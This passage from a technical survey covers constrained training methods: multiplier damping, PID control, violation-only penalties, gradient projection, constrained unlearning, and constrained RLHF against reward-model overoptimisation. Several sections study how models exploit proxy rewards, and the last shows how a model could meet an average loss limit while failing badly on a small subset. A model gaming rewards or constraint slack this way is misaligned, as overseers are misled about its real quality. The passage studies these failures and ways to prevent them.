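In the 4x and x² example with k = 10, the multiplier rises from 0 to 2.76, 3.51 and then 3.79 in three rounds as it converges to 4. Training a neural network to convergence in every round takes too much compute, so developers usually take one parameter step per multiplier update, which means they need damping again.

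A very large k also causes problems. Hager, in *Dual Techniques for Constrained Optimization*, notes that augmented Lagrangians can be ill-conditioned, meaning they curve far more steeply in some directions than in others, and that the penalty term can cause instability. In the cosine example, with a parameter step of 0.1, any k above about 27 makes x overshoot by more at each step. A developer who raises the damping may therefore need to take smaller parameter steps.

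### PID controllers

The PID controller is the standard feedback controller in engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to multipliers in safe reinforcement learning in 2020. The basic form is

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × sum of past violations + K_D × latest change in the loss)

where the three K's are fixed gains and slack counts as a negative violation. The sum of past violations is the plain multiplier, and K_I is its step size. The K_P term is Platt and Barr's damping. Only the K_D term is new. It raises the multiplier while the loss is climbing, even if the loss is still below the limit.

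That early warning is sensitive to noise. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across batches, the difference between two batches' losses has a standard deviation of about 0.07. With K_D = 10, noise alone would move the multiplier by about 0.7 at each step, which is more than its correct value in the cosine example. A developer who estimates the loss from small batches should probably start with K_D at zero.

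### A multiplier that falls slowly

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, take a different approach and let the multiplier fall more slowly than it rises. With r for the reference loss minus the threshold, the rule is

- if r is above zero, raise λ by ρ|r|
- otherwise, lower λ by αρ|r|

Here ρ is the step size and α is 0.1, so slack lowers the multiplier a tenth as fast as an equal violation raises it. The multiplier stays high after a violation, which should prevent the next one. The paper calls this a permanent ratchet, but the multiplier does fall if the slack lasts, as it did on one of the paper's benchmarks.

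Slow decay does not fix the cosine problem. If the multiplier in the table above fell at a tenth of the speed from step 15 on, it would still be about 1.25 at step 20, and by then x would have dropped to 0. The component would stay within the limit but earn none of the reward that the limit allows.

With noisy batches, the rule also makes the limit stricter than intended. The multiplier stops drifting only when its average rise equals its average fall, and since each fall counts for a tenth as much, the true loss has to sit below the limit. For normally distributed noise and α = 0.1, the gap is 0.9 standard deviations. The language model from the discussion of thresholds has a starting loss of 2.00, a limit of 2.02 and batch noise of 0.05. Its loss would settle near 1.975, so training would have to improve on the starting model to satisfy a constraint meant to allow a slightly higher loss.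 Averaging the loss over many batches before each update shrinks the gap.

### Penalising only violations

Without a learned multiplier there is nothing to oscillate. One such method is to put a fixed weight on violations alone:

maximise D − λ × max(0, R − ε)

In the 4x and x² example, there is no penalty below x = 0.5, so x rises to that point. Just above it, the objective's slope is 4 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. Any weight of at least 4 therefore gives x = 0.5, whereas an ordinary penalty with a weight of 10 gives x = 0.2. The developer needs only a weight at least as large as the optimal multiplier, though that minimum still depends on the reward's scale.

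The method also solves the cosine problem, which no ordinary weight can solve. In this method, any weight above 0.577 makes x = π/6 better than nearby points, and any weight above 1.73 makes it the best point overall.

However, the penalty switches on abruptly at the threshold, so it works poorly with gradient descent. In the first example, with a weight of 10 and a parameter step of 0.01, x jitters between about 0.44 and 0.54. A larger weight makes the jumps bigger. This may be why van Rozendaal and colleagues, who tried such a penalty for image compression, often failed to bring the error down to the threshold.

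Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue for it in language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They start from Safe-RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while a learned multiplier limits the average harmfulness of its responses, as scored by a cost model. They object that learned multipliers need tuning and make training unstable, and that the theory guarantees safety only on average over training, which is little use to a developer who deploys the final model. The oscillating run above, with its average loss of 0.45, illustrates this last point.

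Their theorem says that a weight of at least R_max/δ keeps the violation of the best solution to at most δ, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. The reasoning is a comparison of totals:

1. A model that satisfies the constraint pays no penalty, so its total is just its reward.
2. A model that exceeds the limit by more than δ pays a penalty larger than R_max, which wipes out any reward it could earn.
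3. The second model therefore has the lower total and cannot be the best solution.

The proof assumes that the compliant model's reward is not negative, but the theorem allows rewards down to −R_max, which require a weight twice as large. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best solution, and its limit applies only to the average response, so individual responses can be harmful. Pandit and colleagues ignored the formula and chose a moderate weight by trying several.

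Their experiments separate the penalty from the new cost model that they also introduced. Human evaluators judged one response to each prompt.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF's | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe-RLHF's | Violation-only penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Violation-only penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

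The penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 with the new one. This favours the penalty, although the prompts came from the researchers' own evaluation set. The test also measured only final responses, so it doesn't show that less oscillation caused the improvement.

In another of their tests, with a weight of 30, all responses fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, which says that increasing the weight beyond the optimal multiplier should not change the best solution. It probably happened because a heavy penalty disturbs training each time a batch crosses the limit. The weight then has to be large enough to enforce the constraint but small enough to train with, and finding that range takes some of the same trial and error as tuning an ordinary penalty.

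### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection changes the direction of each update instead of the objective. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced an influential version, Gradient Episodic Memory, in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another. The method stores some examples from each old task. Before each update, it checks whether the proposed step would raise the loss on any old task's stored examples. If so, it uses the closest step that would not.

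Suppose a network has two parameters, and raising the second one raises the loss on the old examples. The method changes a proposed step of (2, 1) to (2, 0), because the original step would raise that loss. It leaves a step of (2, −1) unchanged, because that step lowers the loss.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply the idea to safety training, which can make a language model worse at other things. They keep small reference sets for the abilities they want to preserve. Training proceeds as follows:

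1. Every few steps, compute the gradient of the loss on each reference set.
2. Turn these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions.
3. At every step, compute the safety gradient and subtract whatever part of it lies along those directions.

Unlike Gradient Episodic Memory, this removes the overlap even when it would have helped, so (2, −1) would also become (2, 0).

They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first on examples of safe answers and then on preferences between answers. The reference data covered helpfulness and truthfulness, with about 200 samples for each. The table shows scores out of 100 for refusing harmful requests (StrongReject), following instructions (IFEval), recalling facts (SimpleQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

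| Training | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety data only | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Safety data mixed with general data | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Safety data with projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Projection kept nearly all of the instruction-following and factual recall without weakening refusals, though general knowledge fell slightly further than with safety data alone. The results were more mixed for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, where instruction-following fell from 67.3 to 57.7 with projection and to 43.3 without it, and the refusal score dropped from 99.9 to 94.5. In the supervised stage, projection raised the training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took over four hours.

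Sun and colleagues describe the method as constrained optimisation, but it has no threshold. Each step should leave the reference losses unchanged, but this holds only approximately, when steps are small and gradients are up to date. When they computed the reference directions only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5, compared with 3.35 when they refreshed them every five steps.

Without a threshold, the final reference loss can depend on the step size, as the 4x and x² example shows. At x = 0 the reference loss is flat, so projection removes nothing and the first step takes x to 0.4. The reference loss now has a slope, and because there is only one parameter, projection removes every later step entirely. x stays at 0.4 with a loss of 0.16. Doubling the step size would leave x at 0.8 with a loss of 0.64. A large network has many more directions to move in, but small increases in the reference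 loss can still add up, and projection does not reverse them. A developer who has promised to stay under a particular loss should measure it during training and be ready to stop.

### Unlearning with a limit on the retain loss

Machine unlearning is a good test of these remedies because it directly limits a reference loss, the loss on the retain set. Entesari and colleagues use the plain multiplier update. Their forget loss uses logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For each token in the unwanted text, the loss is the squared gap between the highest logit and the average logit, so it reaches zero when all the logits are equal.

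During a warm start of a few epochs, λ stays fixed while training minimises the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. After that, a multiplier step follows every parameter step and uses the retain loss from the same batch.

Entesari and colleagues add that a fixed weight can cause overfitting and slow the forgetting if it keeps lowering a retain loss that is already acceptable. A learned multiplier avoids this by falling to zero while the constraint has slack, but nothing protects the retained data during that part of the cycle.

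The method was tested on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors. The model had to forget 10% of these facts. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Utility before | Utility after | Forgetting | Best rival's forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.595 | 0.602 | 0.740 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.914 | 0.676 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 | 0.725 | 0.960 | 0.900 |
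| Gemma 7B | 0.638 | 0.602 | 0.933 | 0.744 |

The method caused more forgetting than any other on all four models, and utility fell only on Gemma. Results were mixed on the news part of MUSE, a benchmark of real text, where ROUGE measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. With Llama 2 7B, overlap on the retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the worst result of the five methods, although the method also caused the most forgetting. With the 13B model, GradDiff, which subtracts the loss on the unwanted text from the retain loss, was slightly better at both retaining and forgetting.

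These tests provide little evidence about the effect of the constraint itself, because the competing methods all used an untuned trade-off weight of 1 and had different forget losses from the new method. A fairer test would have kept the new forget loss and compared the learned multiplier with several fixed weights.

### BLADE

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues designed BLADE partly in response to the oscillations they saw in Entesari and colleagues' method. In their training curves for the books part of MUSE, that method's retain loss swings repeatedly. BLADE's retain loss spikes once, after which the multiplier stays high and both losses fall smoothly.

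BLADE trains only a small set of added weights (LoRA adapters) and leaves the original model frozen. Each round has three parts:

1. Take three gradient steps on the retain loss alone, to repair damage from the previous round.
2. Take one smaller step on the forget loss plus λr + (ρ/2) × max(0, r)², with r measured on a fresh batch.
3. Raise or lower λ by the asymmetric rule.

The repair loop resembles a method Degrave and Korshunova describe, which trains on the constraint alone until the component satisfies it, then takes a step on the main objective. They warn that each round of constraint training can undo progress on the objective, and that a single noisy batch can trigger unnecessary repairs. BLADE always takes three repair steps, and takes as many as nine more only if the retain loss exceeds twice the threshold.

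The forget loss increases the model's uncertainty about each unwanted token until that uncertainty reaches 70% of its maximum. Beyond that point the token contributes no gradient, so forgetting stops by itself.

The threshold is a multiple of the average retain loss in an initial set of repair steps. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say this needs no manual calibration across benchmarks, but they set the multiple to 0.85 for TOFU and 3.2 for the other benchmarks. The retain loss can more than triple when the multiple is 3.2. Meeting the 0.85 threshold requires the loss to fall below its initial average, so the starting model will usually violate the constraint, and TOFU loses the guarantee of feasibility that relative thresholds normally give.

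The next table compares the two methods on a combined score for forgetting and retention, averaged over five runs. KnowUndo is a benchmark of copyrighted and private information.

| Test | BLADE | Entesari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1B, forget 1% | 0.808 | 0.690 |
| TOFU 1B, forget 5% | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| TOFU 1B, forget 10% | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| TOFU 3B, forget 1% | 0.846 | 0.742 |
| TOFU 3B, forget 5% | 0.842 | 0.843 |
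| TOFU 3B, forget 10% | 0.836 | 0.857 |
| MUSE books | 0.818 | 0.600 |
| MUSE news | 0.544 | 0.577 |
| KnowUndo copyright | 0.477 | 0.442 |
| KnowUndo privacy | 0.605 | 0.546 |

BLADE's lead on TOFU shrinks as the amount to forget grows. On the 3B model, it is level at 5% and behind at 10%. It is also behind on MUSE news, but its score there holds up much better under larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. The older method's score fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times larger, and to 0.02 after two requests in a row. BLADE stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in both tests, through as many as four requests.

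Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that the oscillations may explain the older method's fragility, but their ablations, run once each on MUSE books, are at least as strong evidence that the forget loss is responsible. The full method scored 0.823. When they swapped in the forget loss from Entesari and colleagues and kept everything else, including the multiplier, the score fell to zero. With the multiplier and the squared penalty both switched off, the score was 0.233, so the method needs some enforcement of the constraint. Removing the repair loop barely changed the score, to 0.819.

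None of these ablations isolates the asymmetric update. The closest evidence is a sweep of α from 0.01 to 1, where 1 means the multiplier falls as fast as it rises. Across three benchmarks, changing α moved the score by at most 0.07. BLADE's lead on MUSE books is 0.218, so most of it must come from something else. On KnowUndo privacy, the sweep moved the score by 0.063 and the lead is 0.059, so the choice of α could matter more there. Slow decay may make the curves smoother, but it seems unlikely to improve the final model much.

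In the same sweeps, raising the penalty strength ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 destroyed the model's usefulness on MUSE books. BLADE is also slower than the older method, taking 112 minutes on MUSE books compared with 75, though it needs about half the memory. Neither method removes knowledge permanently. One pass of training on the forgotten TOFU data reduced the combined score by 69% on average for BLADE and by 61% for the older method.

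### Reading the curves

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss swings regularly around the limit | The multiplier is still high when each violation ends | Add damping, or the K_P term of a PID controller |
| The loss jumps across the limit at every step | The damping or penalty is too strong for the parameter step | Reduce the damping, the penalty or the parameter step |
| The multiplier jumps about while the average loss is steady | Batch noise | Average over more batches, and set K_D to zero |
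| The loss stays well below the limit while the multiplier is high | The multiplier falls too slowly | Let it fall faster, or average the loss before each update |
| The loss settles above the limit under a violation-only penalty | The weight is below the optimal multiplier | Raise the weight |
| The reference loss creeps up under gradient projection | Outdated reference gradients, or steps that are too large | Refresh the gradients more often, or take smaller steps |

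## Constrained training against reward-model overoptimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT, the reward is a model's prediction of which answers people will prefer. This prediction is only a proxy for what people think, and overoptimisation means increasing the predicted reward past the point where the answers' true quality starts to fall.

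### Measuring overoptimisation

Finding that point takes many true judgements, and people are too slow and expensive to supply them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy while recording the proxy and gold scores.

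As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe it, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants:

- With best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the gold score is d(α − βd).
- With reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β ln d).

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

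A 6-billion-parameter language model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. But reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method will not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A heavier penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, much as stopping early would. Penalised models had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, but their gold scores were no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL threshold cannot improve the gold score at a given divergence either, and its advantage over a penalty is that the developer can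 set the stopping point directly.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in d fit about as well.

### A threshold inside the KL penalty

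Some developers were already using a KL threshold in 2019, under another name. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to write in a given style and to summarise articles, and subtracted β times the KL divergence from the reward. This penalty kept the model in the range where the reward model was valid. The human judges in the style tasks rated only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

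Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let training adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the divergence is twice the target, the error is clipped from 1 to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update and doubles in 35 updates. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) points out that β behaves like a Lagrange multiplier whose threshold is the target. In particular, β resembles GECO's multiplier because each update multiplies it by a factor and it never reaches zero.

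Adjusting the coefficient slowly is a problem here too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive coefficient that started at 0.05. By the middle of training, the model had moved so far from the reference that the KL penalty outweighed the reward, and the reward began to drop.

The method is still in use. *Pixelis* (2026) uses a PID controller to steer the divergence towards 0.15 nats per token, and aims to keep it between 0.10 and 0.20. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats for a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token. A developer who copies a KL target therefore needs to check whether it is per token or per response.

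### How much divergence the data can support

Ziegler and colleagues wanted comparable runs, and nothing tied their targets to the point where quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer a basis for choosing one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer with M comparisons and a KL limit of K can improve the average reward by at most

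σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this bound reflects how much a model can improve by moving K nats from its starting point, and the logarithm reflects how much it can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of ln n. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the bound, but it gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

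The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can raise it by about 2.3 nats (the natural logarithm of 10). This rule helps to update a limit that already works, but not to choose the first one, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody can readily measure for a real model.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, fitting the peak gold score to the square root of ln M gave an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. Using ln M without the square root gave 0.990, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. They fitted the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model. The rule for setting K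 is therefore a reasonable guess that still needs a direct test.

### Finding proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues put their thresholds on the rewards. They define a "proxy point" as the value beyond which a proxy reward stops helping, and they train the model to reach that value but not exceed it.

They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues, using two rewards. METEOR measures how well the words match those of the real next line, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier puts the generated line in the same category as the real one, such as a question or a piece of information, and 0 otherwise.

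The evaluation used the average of six other metrics in place of human judgement. Three measured overlap with the real line (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2), and three measured the variety and length of the output. Moskovitz and colleagues say they wanted a metric that would fall if either reward was overoptimised, and were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints prevent overoptimisation where it is known to occur, but not how often it occurs in practice.

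They found the proxy points as follows:

1. Train five models on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF) with no KL penalty.
2. Throughout each run, record both rewards and the evaluation score.
3. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two rewards, and ignore regions with little data.
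4. Take the highest point of the surface.

The evaluation score rose and then fell in both sets of runs, so each reward had its own proxy point. But the surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which did not match those two separate points.

A made-up example shows why. Let a and b be two rewards, and let true quality be a + b − a² − b² − ab. Quality is highest when both rewards are 0.33. Suppose that training on either reward alone also raises the other, half as fast. Quality in each single-reward run then peaks when the trained reward is 0.43. A developer who used 0.43 for both would overshoot, and quality would be 0.31 instead of 0.33, because the peak in a single-reward run depends on the value of the other reward.

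The surface is an unreliable guide, though, because it was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, with 66 coefficients, and none of the ten runs had reached its highest point.

### At least, at most or exactly

Moskovitz and colleagues compared three constrained methods with two that use fixed weights.

| Method | Objective | Condition on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the pretrained model | At least its threshold |
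| All-PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards | At most its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the pretrained model | Exactly its threshold |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the weighted squared distance from the thresholds | None |
| PPO | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards, with a KL target | None |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO maximise closeness to the pretrained model instead of reward. Once a reward has a value it should not exceed, there is no reason to maximise it, but many models could reach that value, so training needs a way to choose among them. Moskovitz and colleagues choose the model with the lowest KL divergence from the pretrained model, following Gao and colleagues, who describe KL as a resource that optimisation uses up. Without the reward thresholds, this objective would favour leaving the pretrained model unchanged, since its divergence is zero.

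μ-PPO requires each reward to be at least its threshold, while ξ-PPO requires it to equal the threshold, so the two methods differ once a reward passes its threshold. In μ-PPO, the multiplier on that reward falls towards zero and training stops pushing the reward up, but the reward can still rise as a side effect of raising the other one. In ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative, which pushes the reward back down.

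As in the earlier convex problems, fixed weights could in theory produce the same models. The model that earns a given average reward with the least divergence has the form

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(μ × reward)

where μ is the multiplier. A KL penalty with weight β leads to the same formula, with μ = 1/β. Take a prompt with two equally likely answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Requiring an average reward of 0.9, limiting the divergence to 0.37 nats and setting the KL weight to 0.455 all produce the same model, which gives the better answer 90% of the time. With two rewards, a KL target and the right balance between the reward weights would likewise do the work of two positive multipliers.

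### Bounded multipliers

Moskovitz and colleagues found that noise made the multipliers unstable, so they restricted the range of the weights. In μ-PPO, a sigmoid function turns each multiplier into a number s between 0 and 1. With two rewards, each update then gives

- a weight of s₁ to intent
- a weight of s₂ to METEOR
- a weight of 2 − s₁ − s₂ to staying close to the pretrained model.

The weights always add up to 2. If both rewards are far below their thresholds and s₁ and s₂ rise to 0.9, closeness gets a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.8 if s₁ and s₂ fall to 0.1. ξ-PPO instead uses the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so allows negative weights.

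A weight bounded by a sigmoid can get stuck near its limit. The sigmoid's slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 in the middle of the range but about 0.01 when s is 0.99, so the same violation changes a weight near the limit about 25 times more slowly than one in the middle. Moskovitz and colleagues saw similar sticking with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, so they kept it low.

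They also measured constraint violations from the rewards the model actually earned, instead of using the predictions of the second network that PPO trains to estimate future reward. Those predictions are poor early in training, so the model could appear to meet a constraint that it was violating.

### Results on DailyDialog

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO carried on past the proxy point for intent, which may explain the difference. All-PPO kept both rewards below their thresholds but scored lower. Its objective pushes up the same rewards that its constraints hold down, and in one run that Moskovitz and colleagues show, the multipliers and rewards swung widely throughout training.

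To make the comparison fair, they gave each fixed-weight method ten runs to find its best weights, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. However, the PPO baseline used the adaptive coefficient from Ziegler and colleagues, with a KL target of 0.5, rather than a pure penalty. The experiment therefore compared thresholds on the rewards with a threshold on the divergence.

The baseline was also tuned less thoroughly than ten runs might suggest. The ten settings varied only the weights on intent and METEOR, and four of them weighted the two equally and differed only in overall scale, which an adaptive KL coefficient largely cancels. None varied the KL target, even though the evaluation score also rose and fell with divergence. A better target might have closed some of the gap.

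Moskovitz and colleagues then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long with the same settings, and ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable. This is the strongest result in favour of constraints, because weights chosen for their performance after 128,000 steps may work only because training stops there, while a threshold means the same thing however long training lasts.

The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both by 10%, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. When they raised both by 10%, the divergence did not restrain training, and the rewards rose past the point where they were useful. This can happen because, if both rewards stay below their thresholds, s₁ and s₂ approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero. Thresholds taken from the single-reward runs also did worse than those from the fitted surface.

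### Searching for thresholds in one run

Ten exploratory runs and a final one add up to about 1.4 million training steps. Moskovitz and colleagues cut this to 256,000 by searching for the thresholds during a single run, using the Nelder-Mead method. With two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. At each round:

1. Train the model with ξ-PPO until it reaches a new pair of thresholds.
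2. Measure the evaluation score there.
3. Replace the worst corner of the triangle, usually with a point on the opposite side of the other two.

The search reached strong evaluation scores, but the first triangle had to start near the pretrained model's own scores. Otherwise, the method proposed pairs that the model could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Each pair could use at most an eighth of the training steps, so that an unreachable pair did not use up the run. In one of the two searches shown, the triangle settled on a local peak and missed the best one. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the range of achievable pairs was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good one.

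All of these methods need some way to measure true quality, whether to tune weights or to find proxy points. This was easy in the experiment because a computer calculated the metrics. With human judges, each point on the surface and each corner of the triangle would require a new round of ratings. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested only one dataset, two rewards and a model that was small even in 2023. The model gave poor replies under every training method. For example, the ξ-PPO version replied "What did you do?" to a speaker who said they had not got into New York University.

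### A rerun with a learned reward

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO in a setting closer to ordinary RLHF. The language model was Alpaca-7B, the gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and a single proxy reward model of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters replaced METEOR and intent. They ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, recorded the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and used the lowest of these proxy scores as the threshold.

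The constraint kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the value of the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. Training was also unstable, and response length varied unpredictably.

The gold score can change while the proxy score stays constant because many models have the same average proxy reward. Some reach that reward by giving better answers and others by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the ideal case, minimising the divergence would select one of these models and the gold score would settle, so the continuing changes suggest that training had not converged.

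Both groups may also have set their thresholds too low. They identified proxy points in runs without a KL penalty but applied them in runs that minimise KL. Gao and colleagues found that at the same divergence, and hence the same gold score, a penalised run has a higher proxy score. If this also holds for the constrained run, its gold score would peak at a higher proxy score, and the threshold would stop training too early. A developer could check for this by measuring true quality again during the constrained run.

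This rerun is evidence against proxy-point thresholds, but it isn't decisive. Dai and colleagues were testing ξ-PPO as a rival to their own method, and they replaced the tanh on its multipliers with clipping to between −1 and 1. They did this because their runs had few steps and tanh kept the multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraint. They also used only one reward, whereas ξ-PPO was originally designed to balance several.

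The proposed method restricts which tokens the model can choose instead of how much reward it can earn. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. During reinforcement learning, any token to which the reward model gives a probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported, and training assigns it a very low value. Other tokens keep their usual values.

The reasoning is that a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. In one PPO run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when the new response contained only supported tokens, and on 58% when it did not. In the main experiments, the gold score rose steadily under the new method, while most of the other methods overoptimised. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new method beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158, while ordinary PPO's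 win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8%. Dai and colleagues did not include ξ-PPO in that test.

Developers can also keep improving the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers in each. Overoptimisation shrank, especially when the reward model was trained on the comparisons from every round, but some remained after the fourth. Each new reward model presumably has its own proxy point, so a developer who combined retraining with thresholds would have to measure that point again in every round.

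### Guarantees for the final model

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other plain multiplier methods, has guarantees only for the average over training, not for the final model. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) aim to provide guarantees for the final model in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

The gap is easiest to see in a problem with no curvature, such as one where x is adjusted to raise the product xy and y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both change at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outwards around the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 0.5% at every step and by 64% over 100 steps. A developer cannot easily deploy the average of the iterates instead, because, as Pandit and colleagues note, averaging the parameters of a large model over training is not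 possible.

Li and colleagues use an "optimistic" update, which anticipates the next violation. In place of the current violation, the multiplier responds to

2 × current violation − previous violation

If the violation was 0.5 at the last step and is 0.3 now, the rule updates the multiplier as if the violation were 0.1, because it is shrinking. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel, leaving only the latest violation. The rule is therefore almost the same as a PID controller in which K_P equals K_I, and it damps oscillations for the same reason.

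In Li and colleagues' full method, the language model's update also looks ahead. They prove that if training can choose any probabilities over responses, the final model and multipliers approach the solution, with the error bound shrinking by a constant factor at each step. For a real network, the final model comes within a distance of the solution that depends on how accurate the updates are. The proof requires that some model satisfies every constraint with slack.

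One example has two possible answers. One of them earns a reward of 1, but the constraint allows the model to give it at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best solution is to leave the model unchanged. With a KL weight of only 0.05, there was little curvature to damp oscillations, and the plain method kept oscillating while the optimistic method converged.

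Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B to be helpful under a safety constraint. The optimistic method produced a model that met the constraint, while the model trained with the plain method became less safe. They had chosen large step sizes to destabilise the plain method, so the test shows that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings better, but not that it is needed when settings are chosen carefully. Unlike the version in the proof, the tested version used an ordinary PPO update for the language model and applied the look-ahead step only to the multiplier.

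The evaluation used the same reward and safety models as training. It could show whether the final model met its threshold according to those models, but not whether training had overoptimised either one.

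## Checking whether a satisfied constraint prevents gaming

A language model with a reference loss of 2.00 and a threshold of 2.02 can become 2 nats worse on 1% of the reference examples and still satisfy the constraint, because this raises the average loss by only 0.02. If it also improves by 0.01 nats on the other 99%, it can become almost 3 nats worse on the 1%.

That is enough to allow the failure in the French-English-German relay. Suppose 1% of the reference sentences mention a child and each sentence has ten tokens. An extra 2 nats per token is 20 nats per sentence. If all 20 fall on the word "child", its probability can drop by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the translator could write "punk" every time without exceeding the limit.

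### How training uses the slack

When the reward and the reference loss conflict, training tends to push the reference loss up to its limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove this for the best model under a limit on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that reacts more strongly to large changes in probability. The best model's divergence equals the limit unless the limit is loose enough for the model to give only its highest-reward responses.

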